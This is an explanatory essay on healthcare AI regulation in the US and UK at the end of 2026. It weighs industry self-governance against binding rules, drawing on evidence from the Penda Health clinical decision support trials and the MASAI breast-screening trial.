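# Whether the healthcare industry should act on AI safety before governments regulate

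## Healthcare AI and the rules that apply to it at the end of 2026

Healthcare AI is software that uses machine learning to do work that clinicians, hospital staff or patients would otherwise do, such as reading a scan, estimating a risk, writing up a consultation or answering a question about symptoms. Some of this software falls under medical device law, which also covers pacemakers and X-ray machines, but much of it does not. Makers of covered software must meet safety requirements before they sell it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates them in the United Kingdom. Both agencies spent 2026 revising their approach to AI, and neither has finished.

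Supporters of voluntary self-governance want companies, hospitals and professions to set their own AI safety standards and follow them now, without waiting for a law to require it. Critics doubt that these groups will keep to such standards once doing so costs them money. They prefer formal rules, which are set by law or by a regulator and carry penalties for violations. The right approach may well depend on the kind of product.

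### Four products and the harm they can do

A scan-flagging tool analyses brain scans or X-rays as they arrive and moves the ones that look urgent to the top of the radiologist's list. AI already helps doctors interpret acute stroke scans in every stroke unit in England, according to Health Tech World's *New Commission aims to help accelerate NHS use of AI*. The patient most at risk is the one whose bleed or clot the software misses. A radiologist will still look at that scan, but perhaps later than if scans were read in order of arrival, because flagged scans go first. A tool that flags too many scans also does harm, because radiologists stop treating a flag as a reason to hurry.

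Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delaying treatment can be fatal. A hospital sepsis model runs in the background of the electronic patient record system, combines vital signs and laboratory results into a score, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. If a patient is getting worse and the model doesn't send an alert, staff may take the lack of an alert as reassurance. If alerts come too often, staff learn to dismiss them, and some patients get antibiotics they did not need. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but causes more false alarms, so someone has to decide how to balance missed cases against false alarms. A model that works well in the hospital that supplied its training data can also work badly in another hospital, where the patients and record-keeping differ.

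An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Most newer ones use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. These models sometimes produce statements with no basis in what anyone said, known as hallucinations. If an invented symptom or a missing allergy goes uncorrected, the next clinician may take the note as accurate. The main protection is the doctor who checks the draft before signing it, often at the end of a long clinic.

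When a chatbot advises patients, no clinician checks its output before they act on it. Someone with chest pain who is wrongly told it is probably indigestion may stay at home. False alarms frighten healthy people and send them to emergency departments.

### When software counts as a medical device

In both countries, whether a product is legally a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. British law counts software as a medical device if its intended purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. The manufacturer's label, instructions and advertising are the evidence of that intention. Neither the underlying technology nor use in a hospital is enough to decide whether a product qualifies.

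Two worked examples in MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance published on 29 July, show that whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device can depend on what its maker claims. A scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to check is not a device, but the same scribe is one if it is sold with the claim that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" will not keep a product outside medical device law if the sales material makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

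The rules for a British device depend on its risk class. In class I, the lowest, the manufacturer declares its own product compliant. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called an approved body must certify it. Software that "allows direct diagnosis" belongs in class IIa, and the MHRA interprets that phrase broadly to include software that gives decisive information for a diagnosis, or that its maker claims can support a clinician in diagnostic tasks. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had to monitor devices already in use and to report and investigate serious problems, as Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) explains.

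American law starts from a similar definition, then takes some software back out. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. As the law firm Covington sets out, the software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals.
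2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Each criterion leaves room for interpretation. The FDA explains how it reads the criteria in nonbinding guidance, which developers can use to judge when to expect the agency's oversight.

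### What the FDA stopped enforcing in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced two such documents. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers the four criteria, and *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products for healthy living. Both rely heavily on enforcement discretion, a regulator's stated choice not to enforce a rule against certain products.

Under the previous guidance, from 2022, software was a device if it gave a clinician one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it produced a risk score for a particular disease. The FDA has not declared that either type now meets the third criterion. It has said that it will not enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It also gives several risk scores as examples of products it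 will not pursue, including one that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that this example is narrow, since the same function would need FDA review if it used genetic data without established relevance or predicted an event within the next 24 hours. They also note that the agency can withdraw this discretion at any time, unlike a new reading of the statute.

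The change on wellness products went further. The FDA had earlier sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness wearable, because the FDA said estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing hypertension. Now a wearable may estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose without review if the sensing is non-invasive, the maker claims only wellness uses, and the output does not guide medical management. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) gives the example of a glucose wearable for tracking nutrition, which qualifies only if it has no tiny needles and the maker specifically warns diabetics and pre-diabetics not to use it.

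The FDA issued both documents without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. A day later, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

Law firms disagree about how much this changes. Sheppard Mullin sees a significant shift, but Covington says there is no fundamental deregulation because most of the FDA's existing policy on decision support survives. Covington is right about the legal text, but the practical position has reversed for developers of risk scores. In 2022 the FDA expected them to submit an application, and in 2026 it will let many such scores reach clinicians without one. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA used to be too cautious about low-risk software, but they still worry about patients if developers have not properly validated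 these scores.

### Which of the four products a regulator reviews

The rules cover the scan-flagging tool most fully. It analyses medical images, so it fails the first American criterion and needs FDA authorisation. In Britain, it should fall into class IIa and need assessment by an approved body, because it provides information for a diagnosis.

Sepsis models are harder to classify. Routine vital signs taken at intervals do not count as a "pattern" under the FDA's guidance, so a model that uses only those can pass the first criterion, but one that uses continuous monitoring cannot. A sepsis score also resembles the cardiovascular score that the agency has decided not to regulate. But sepsis develops over hours, and the FDA holds that a clinician making a time-critical decision cannot independently review the basis for a recommendation. By that reasoning, a model that warns of imminent sepsis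 is a device and needs FDA review. Borderline cases are uncertain because the FDA has never defined "time-critical", and a developer can lengthen the prediction window or describe the output as background information.

British rules on sepsis models look stricter on paper, though practice may be looser. The MHRA treats a probability of disease that clinicians will rely on for treatment as decisive information, which puts the software in class IIa. Software that monitors vital signs for immediate danger can fall in class IIb. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* summarises the commission's findings that manufacturers have self-declared many AI-enabled products as class I, which leaves the products' risks and benefits poorly understood.

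Regulators in both countries leave most ambient scribes unreviewed. The FDA has signalled that software that helps with clinical documentation is administrative support, although Covington finds it unclear how far that extends. Britain's July guidance puts transcription, summaries, draft letters and suggested billing or diagnostic codes outside device law if a clinician checks the output and the codes match terms that someone spoke. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or independently orders tests is a device.

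That guidance loosened an existing requirement. The NHS had previously required suppliers to hold class I registration before joining its registry of scribes, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* notes that at least one well-known product, TORTUS, had declared itself a class I device. The loss is limited because class I registration involves no independent assessment, but registration did place legal duties on the maker. Doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* object that clinicians must now judge the accuracy of products nobody has trained them to assess. Hospitals, as buyers, also take on some of the work. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* tells them to look closely at what a scribe can do and to make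 sure it has device certification where the law requires it.

The United States and Britain differ on software that drafts a report and adds a diagnosis. The FDA may choose not to enforce its device rules for a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, if a clinician stays in the loop and the tool does not process the image itself. The MHRA classes as a device a tool that drafts a report from dictation and test results and suggests diagnoses for review. The comparison is not quite exact, because the tool in the British example shows the clinician little or none of its reasoning, which would also count against it under the FDA's fourth criterion.

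The rules are least settled for chatbots that patients use. The American exclusion for decision support covers only software for health professionals, so a chatbot meant to diagnose patients remains a device in principle. Yet the January guidance contains no new policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers, and software that merely encourages a healthy lifestyle is outside the definition by statute. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said of the agency's approach to tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT or Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion". Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports that Makary would guard only against major safety concerns. British law is stricter with a chatbot sold for medical advice, because even an indicative diagnosis given to a lay user may count as direct diagnosis and so require class IIa certification. A general-purpose chatbot whose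 maker makes no medical claim does not become a medical device just because millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

### The rules still in preparation

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. The paper's central idea is to place each function of a device on two axes. The first is what the software does, in four steps: inform without directing anyone, direct an action, take an action under a professional's supervision, or act autonomously. The second is the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the paper's example of why both axes matter. Software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if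 professionals supervise both equally.

Chatbots are hard to place on such a grid because one conversation can begin with information and end with an instruction. The FDA is therefore considering how to assess risk over whole conversations, and whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes advice less directive.

For testing before sale, the FDA borrows from the way medicine qualifies doctors. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge, analytical ability, safety behaviour and communication, similar to board examinations. Clinical confirmation, the counterpart of supervised practice, would follow. This might involve running the device on past patients' data, running it silently alongside real care (shadow deployment), having clinicians judge its output on real cases or, for the riskiest products, conducting a randomised trial. The tests would apply to the finished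 product that users see, not to the underlying language model alone. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds that most of this is familiar under new names, but that the FDA does not explain how a developer should set the pass mark for a device whose outputs vary each time.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, through repeat benchmarking, clinicians' review of sampled outputs and checks for declining performance. Lenz observes that the agency has proposed this arrangement for other devices before but has been reluctant to carry it out.

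FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asked the public 26 questions, and comments closed on 19 October. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, that it proposes no change, and that it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. It therefore gives developers no new duties. Crowell & Moring nonetheless advise companies to reconsider any product they had treated as outside the FDA's reach, which is prudent advice for a client.

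Britain has got further, but its proposals are not law either. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent advisory body that the MHRA set up in September 2025, published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The best known is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new AI model would enter use early, under close supervision and only with healthcare providers able to manage it, and could then receive fuller authorisation based on its record there.

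Other recommendations address the gaps described above. The Commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device, a fix for the weaknesses of self-declared class I, monitoring throughout a product's working life, publicly searchable safety information, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. It also wants contracts between manufacturers and hospitals to state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff do not bear them all by default.

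The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, though on staged authorisation it promised only to "explore" pathways. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) lists the next steps: draft MHRA guidance on devices that change after release, due in December 2026, and a full implementation roadmap by spring 2027. The MHRA has also opened applications for a third phase of AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial in which some rules are relaxed for a limited time). This phase will study monitoring after release. Until the roadmap leads to new regulations, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended, still apply.

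The European Union's AI Act is law, but its main duties for medical devices do not yet apply. The Act classes AI medical devices that need independent assessment as high-risk and requires their makers to manage risk, control data quality and provide for human oversight. Those duties were due to take effect in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. Either way, the EU's general medical device rules govern AI devices that hospitals buy at the end of 2026. Some other parts of the Act are in force, including bans on certain manipulative systems and obligations on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which many scribes and chatbots run on.

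### Early safeguards and early deployment

People who argue about whether industry should "move before regulation" often mean different things. Some mean early safeguards, which add to the protection patients already have. For example, a hospital might test a sepsis model on its own patients before switching it on, or a scribe company might count and publish its errors, though no law requires either. Others mean early deployment, or putting a product into use before the law covers it. This exposes patients to the product with only the protection that already exists, which may be very little for a general-purpose chatbot.

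A person can favour early safeguards and oppose early deployment, or the reverse. A hospital that keeps its sepsis model switched off until a local trial succeeds has adopted a safeguard early without deploying anything. A company that launches a symptom chatbot with only a disclaimer has deployed early without adopting a safeguard. Both camps cite the slowness of governments. This is a good reason for early safeguards, because patients already exposed to a product would otherwise be unprotected until regulation arrives. It is a reason for early deployment only if the product does more good than harm in the meantime, which depends on the product and how well anyone has tested it.

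Official plans on both sides of the Atlantic link earlier access to continued monitoring. Staged authorisation would let a model reach patients sooner if its maker and the hospital supervise it and collect evidence. The FDA has similarly suggested accepting less certainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Its current enforcement discretion for risk scores has no such condition. Developers can choose whether to validate a score on new patients before selling it, and the FDA does not intend to ask for the results before sale either way.

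## The case for industry acting first

The argument for acting before governments do has five steps. Few people set out all five, but each has defenders:

1. Patients and clinicians already use healthcare AI. These systems "are deployed now, and the risks are real", writes the NHS pharmacist Yvette Khozam (2025), in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*.
2. Formal rules take years to catch up. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, said in October 2025 that medical device regulations were "largely written before the year of AI", according to Digital Health's *'We can't afford to wait years for AI regulation' says Tallon*.
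3. Unsafe tools can harm patients in the meantime.
4. The people who build and run the tools know most about how they fail. Tarun Kapoor, an executive at the New Jersey hospital group Virtua Health, told HealthLeaders that hospitals must get better at regulating AI "because we're the ones using it".
5. Those who can act should therefore not wait for a law. In Kapoor's words, "You govern yourself at a level higher than the law."

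Many of the same people also argue that delay causes deaths because useful tools reach patients late. That claim supports early deployment, so it is separate from the five steps, which support early safeguards.

### Who makes the argument and what they stand to gain

In 2021, *Enhancing Trust in AI Through Industry Self-Governance*, by Roski, Maier and colleagues, sorted the risks of healthcare AI into 10 groups and the ways of reducing them into 14, covering a product's whole life. Under their plan, industry bodies would choose standards from this list and certify the developers and hospitals that met them. Part of the motive was commercial. Overpromoted products had disappointed buyers, and Roski and colleagues feared another "AI winter", a period in which investment and adoption fall away. They added that industries with good standards of their own had made government action less urgent.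 Four of the five authors worked at Booz Allen, a consulting firm whose health analytics business gains if hospitals keep buying AI. Their plan could still be sound, but standards strong enough to restore buyers' confidence may be too weak to protect patients.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US non-profit led by Brian Anderson, writes voluntary guidance. It originally argued that regulators were struggling to keep up and proposed that industry-led laboratories test AI tools, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Private oversight for AI in healthcare*. CHAI has since dropped the laboratories, Fierce Healthcare reports in *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Anderson told Gizmodo that the coalition has "private sector innovators informing public sector officials", who can then make better policy. Its founding partners include Microsoft, Amazon, Google, UnitedHealth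 and several hospital systems, so many of the innovators sell or buy AI tools. In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, US health officials accused these large organisations of using CHAI to hold back start-ups.

Hospital executives like Kapoor have an interest in keeping control of tools they have already chosen. Many also remember the government pushing electronic records on them before they felt ready.

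Khozam has less to gain, since an NHS pharmacist would probably have to do some of the extra work required by the early safeguards Khozam proposes. Suppliers would disclose how the parts of a multi-agent system communicate, try to provoke dangerous failures before release, and publish the results in the product's safety case. Hospitals would log every AI-written letter or summary, check the logs for gradual changes, and keep a manual system to fall back on.

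In *AI won't wait for regulators*, Zaid Al-Fagih speaks for companies that want quicker approval. Al-Fagih, a former NHS doctor who now runs Rhazes AI, argues that Britain's slow, expensive approval route penalises careful developers and leaves generic chatbots "only a browser tab away". Rhazes would presumably benefit from a cheaper route. But Al-Fagih also wants national bodies to set an enforceable minimum standard and hospitals to decide how to use the approved tools. This is less like self-governance than like co-regulation, in which the state enforces standards that private bodies help to write or check.

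### How many people already use healthcare AI

AI is already common in US hospitals. In 2024, 71% of them used predictive AI, which estimates, for example, a patient's risk of getting worse, according to ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office. In a survey of 2,174 hospitals that year, 31.5% used generative AI built into their patient records and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. These figures are two years old and probably understate current use.

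The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of these, 72% said they used AI for at least one of 17 listed purposes, up from 48% in 2024. (The summary's figure is over 80%, but that includes doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers.) The most common purpose was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, a share that had tripled in two years. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

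Patients are also using AI more. The health research organisation KFF (2026) polled 2,480 US adults in May and found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Of all adults polled, 44% were not confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. In an earlier KFF poll, about one in five of those who used AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason.

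People are already exposed to AI's risks, but self-governance by hospitals covers only some of them. A hospital can test its own sepsis model, but it can't control what a chatbot tells someone at home who can't afford a doctor. Until governments regulate chatbots, only the companies that run them can provide safeguards for that person.

### Slow rules and early harm

National rules are slow. Khozam points out that the NHS's clinical risk standards for software had their last substantial update in 2018 and are designed for software that behaves the same way every time. NHS England began reviewing them only in December 2024. In the United States, Congress has passed no law that regulates health AI directly. State legislatures have moved faster. In 2025 they considered more than 250 bills touching on health AI, and 33 became law, according to Healthcare Brew (2026).

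But Tallon saw slow regulation as a reason to speed it up. Tallon wanted the national commission to finish within about a year, and it did, although the regulations that should follow are still some way off. Tallon also warned against "deregulation that puts patients at risk". Many clinicians agree. In a 2025 poll of 277 healthcare workers that Healthcare Brew cites, 83% said AI needs more regulation. When the AMA asked doctors which regulatory actions would make them more likely to adopt AI, clear rules on liability came first, followed by monitoring after release and more oversight of AI medical devices.

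Some of the most detailed evidence on harm comes from Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, a large language model that comments on a clinician's notes during a visit. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The tool's advice matched local guidelines 99% of the time. Yet in 115 visits (7.8%) it made an actively harmful recommendation, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In another 118 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was gone after the tool's advice.

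*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites these results as an example of AI tools being deployed faster than they are evaluated. The harmful advice most often involved unsuitable medication or left out an important possible diagnosis. The same paper notes that follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. The study therefore shows that dangerous advice got past clinicians and into patients' records, but not that it caused injuries. That is enough to justify safeguards, because a tool that gives bad advice in one visit out of thirteen should be checked before anyone is injured.

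### What Penda learned by testing its own tool

Penda rebuilt AI Consult in January 2025. The new version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, ran in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal at each stage of a visit. Clinicians had to open a red alert before continuing but could overrule it.

Penda then gave AI Consult to half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic, and worked with OpenAI to measure the effect. Kenyan health authorities and an ethics committee approved the research, but no rule required the two organisations to do it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 20,589 visits with the tool to 18,990 without it, across 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16%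 fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

Penda's experience supports the claim that insiders know how a tool fails. Staff watched clinicians at work and found that the system slowed down when many people used it at once, so its advice arrived too late. They also saw that clinicians were ignoring many of its red alerts. Penda made the software faster, coached staff and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from at least 35% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts. A regulator examining the model before release would probably have missed both problems.

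The evidence that patients got healthier is much weaker. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda failed to reach about 60% of patients for follow-up. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The physicians rated written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes may improve the scores more than the care. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

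*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a later trial in the same clinic network that measured patients' health directly. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and again randomised by clinician. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers linked no serious harm to the tool. The trial was too small to detect rare harms, and the paper cites estimates that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

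Penda's history also shows why a company should not be the only judge of its own tool. Soon after introducing the first version of AI Consult, Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases, of which it could score 99, and found no unsafe advice. The physician panel that reviewed records from later in 2024 found harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. If that rate had applied to the 99 scored cases, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. Perhaps the tool's advice got worse within a few months. More likely, the two groups defined harm differently. Penda staff co-wrote the later review, so the company did not conceal the problem. But a company that had stopped after its own audit would have believed that its tool gave no harmful advice.

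Many hospitals know less about their tools than Penda did. ASTP found that most US hospitals using predictive AI checked models for accuracy and bias, but fewer checked all or most of their models. Hospitals can learn how a tool fails by using it, but only if someone checks for failures.

### The cost of useful tools arriving late

Alastair Denniston is the best-known British advocate of moving quickly. "To stand still is not always safer than to move forward," Denniston wrote in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare* in November 2025, adding that delay can harm patients and put small companies that build useful products out of business. Denniston is an eye doctor who chaired the MHRA's national commission, heads a centre for regulatory science and co-authored the 2026 Penda trial. People in those positions gain from better regulation, not from its absence. The essay asks for a regulatory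 system that is safe as well as fast, and it does not support companies that want to skip the regulator.

If Al-Fagih's claim about chatbots is true, delay would do more harm, because a doctor who can't get an approved tool may paste a patient's details into a general one. The AMA's finding that 77% of physicians use AI at least weekly in their personal lives suggests that the temptation exists, but not that slow approval causes doctors to switch, and Al-Fagih offers no evidence that it does. Al-Fagih also says that doctors avoid clinical AI because questions about safety and liability remain unanswered. If so, clearer rules might speed up adoption.

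Delaying a tool can lead to avoidable deaths only if the tool works. Few healthcare AI tools have stronger evidence than the one tested in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast screening funded by public bodies and cancer charities. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers 105,934 women who joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022.

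The main outcome was interval cancer, a breast cancer that screening does not detect and that is diagnosed before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's final screening. According to ecancer, there were 82 cases among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI narrowly met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, but they did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

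Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was the same in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, with 44% less reading work for radiologists in the AI group.

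Half the women in the trial had AI-supported screening from the start, so they did not have to wait for the main result, which came nearly five years after the first woman joined. People worried about delay could still object to that wait, but comparing these women with the rest made it possible to learn whether the screening was safe.

### Whether deploying early helps or harms

A simple calculation shows what the argument from delay needs. Suppose a tool reaches N patients a year, helps a share b of them and harms a share h. Deploying it T years earlier changes the number of patients who do well by:

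N × T × (b − h)

MASAI provides a value for b: the AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women. This figure already accounts for any cancers missed because of the AI, so h covers only harms that the trial did not capture, such as extra missed cancers at a hospital with different scanners, different patients or a newer version of the software. For h to be comparable with b, it should include only harms about as serious as an interval cancer.

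The table shows the result for a programme that screens 100,000 women a year and adopts the tool three years early. The last column instead measures the benefit as the 1.4 extra cancers detected per 1,000 women. This is generous, because finding a cancer does not always prevent harm from it, though the European panel thinks most of the extra cancers were worth finding.

| Harm per 1,000 women (h) | Net result if b is 0.21 per 1,000 | Net result if b is 1.4 per 1,000 |
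|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 helped | 420 helped |
| 0.1 | 33 helped | 390 helped |
| 0.21 | No change | 357 helped |
| 0.5 | 87 harmed | 270 helped |
| 2 | 537 harmed | 180 harmed |

Whether early deployment helps or harms patients depends entirely on b and h. The number of patients and the length of the delay affect only the size of the result. A longer wait for regulation increases the benefit of deploying a good tool early and the harm of deploying a bad one in the same proportion. Slow regulation alone therefore can't justify putting a tool into use before someone has measured b and h.

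Even the benefit (b) is uncertain here. Assuming no further harms, MASAI's confidence interval implies anything from about 185 interval cancers avoided to 95 added.

Measuring h can require many patients. As a rule of thumb, if a harm never occurs among n patients, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. To show that h is below 0.21 per 1,000, a screening programme would need to test about 14,000 women and find no such harm. An audit of 100 cases, like Penda's, could rule out only rates above 3%, more than 140 times that threshold. Tools that help a larger share of patients can pass with smaller tests.

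Testing also delays the benefit if the tool is good. Suppose the programme runs the software for the first of the three years without letting it affect care. If the tool has MASAI's estimated benefit and no further harms, the delay leads to 21 more interval cancers. If the tool would have harmed 2 women per 1,000, and nobody would have noticed without the test, testing avoids a net 537 harms. On these numbers, testing first is better whenever the chance of the harmful case is above about 4%. In practice a year may be too short, since interval cancers can take two years to appear. A hospital would need good evidence to put the chance below 4% for software it has never tried on its own patients.

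Penda's 2024 records allow a rougher version of the same calculation, because they include both kinds of effect. The tool's advice removed a risk in 118 visits and put a harmful recommendation into the final notes in 67, a net gain of 51 visits out of 1,469. These figures come from clinicians' notes and don't measure patients' health, and the errors were surely not all equally serious. Still, if clinicians had accepted all 115 harmful recommendations, the gain would have shrunk to 3 visits, so almost all of the benefit depended on clinicians rejecting bad advice. Pressing staff to follow a tool's alerts is therefore safe only if someone has checked the alerts, as Penda did before pressing its own staff in 2025. In the later trial, an expert panel judged 4.2% of 1,000 red-alert outputs to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

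### Safeguards now, deployment after testing

The case for early safeguards holds up because patients are already exposed to AI tools, binding rules for many of these tools are still some way off, and companies and hospitals can test what they use. It doesn't depend on insiders being the best judges of their own products. Penda's two sets of findings suggest that a company should test early, with a comparison group, and let outsiders decide what counts as harm. If regulators later ask for something stricter, the company will have lost some money but will have evidence it can submit.

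The case for early deployment holds only for tools that have already passed such a test on patients like those they will be used on. The tool tested in MASAI comes close to meeting that condition for breast screening programmes like Sweden's, where waiting longer would waste radiologists' time and probably mean that some cancers are found late. AI Consult is less urgent. Its language model costs about four US cents per patient, and a clinic might reasonably choose it for better notes and fewer errors, but no trial has yet shown that waiting for it harms patients' health.

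Chatbots for patients are harder to judge. The potential benefit may be largest for people who can't afford a doctor, but these people also have nobody to catch a chatbot's mistakes. A company that has measured neither the benefit nor the harm for these users has no basis for saying that delay leads to deaths, because delay might be preventing them.

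## The cases against industry leadership

Critics of industry leadership object to companies and hospitals deciding for themselves how safe AI must be, though few object to a hospital testing its own sepsis model. Some want binding rules because they expect companies to be too lenient with themselves. Others expect large companies to write demanding standards and use them to keep smaller competitors out. The same standard can justify both concerns.

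### Why some critics want binding rules

Supporters of binding rules argue that companies selling AI profit from lenient standards, that careless companies benefit from the reputation careful ones earn, that patients cannot judge the quality of the tools their clinicians use, and that under a voluntary code nobody has to compensate an injured patient.

A company that sets its own standard has an incentive to skip tests, because it pays for them while patients suffer most of the harm from skipping them. Testing also takes time, and companies are often in a hurry. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (January 2026), Glenn Cohen, who directs Harvard Law School's centre for health law and bioethics, calls this pressure a "race dynamic". Companies may be racing to release a product first, start-ups to succeed before their money runs out, and countries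 to beat each other. People in a race overlook ethical problems more easily. Software can also spread very quickly, so an unnoticed fault may reach many patients. Cohen says federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI, and state regulators probably don't either.

Cohen only partly agrees with the case against industry leadership. Cohen wants regulation of any medical AI with medium or high risk, but would count a hospital's own internal controls as regulation, and thinks full FDA review would be too slow and expensive for many products. Cohen argues most firmly for regulating chatbots that consumers use directly, such as those used for mental health, because not even a hospital checks them.

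Industry lobbying gives some support to the claim about lenient standards. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association told the FDA that "locked" AI models, which do not change by themselves after release, may not need monitoring once they are on the market. The association may sincerely believe that locked models are safer, and in one respect they are. But a locked model can become less accurate when the patients around it change. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) notes that FDA draft guidance from January 2025 makes this point. The exemption the association asked for would save its members money and let a known type of failure go unnoticed.

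Free riders also weaken the case for industry leadership. Suppose two companies sell AI scribes, and only one pays clinicians to count the errors in its notes. If hospitals cannot tell the difference, the careless company can charge less and still benefit from the reputation the careful one builds for AI scribes. A law would make both companies pay for the count, whereas the careless one could simply decline to sign a voluntary code.

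Patients can't easily punish a careless company, because many don't know when their clinicians are using AI. A patient who doesn't know about a tool can't refuse it, report its mistakes or choose a hospital that uses a better one. "We have no idea where [AI is] being applied in our care," the patient advocate Grace Cordovano told an FDA advisory committee, according to MedTech Dive. She cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know if AI played a part in decisions or communications about their care.

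Hospitals know more than patients, but many cannot judge an AI tool either. People at large hospital systems told Cohen that properly vetting one complex new algorithm, including how staff will use it, can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Most US hospitals are small community hospitals, and many could not afford that for even one tool. The AMA argued in 2023 that the law should, where possible, require disclosure of key information about how developers design and deploy healthcare AI. Disclosure would help a small hospital choose a tool, but it would still need staff who could understand the information.

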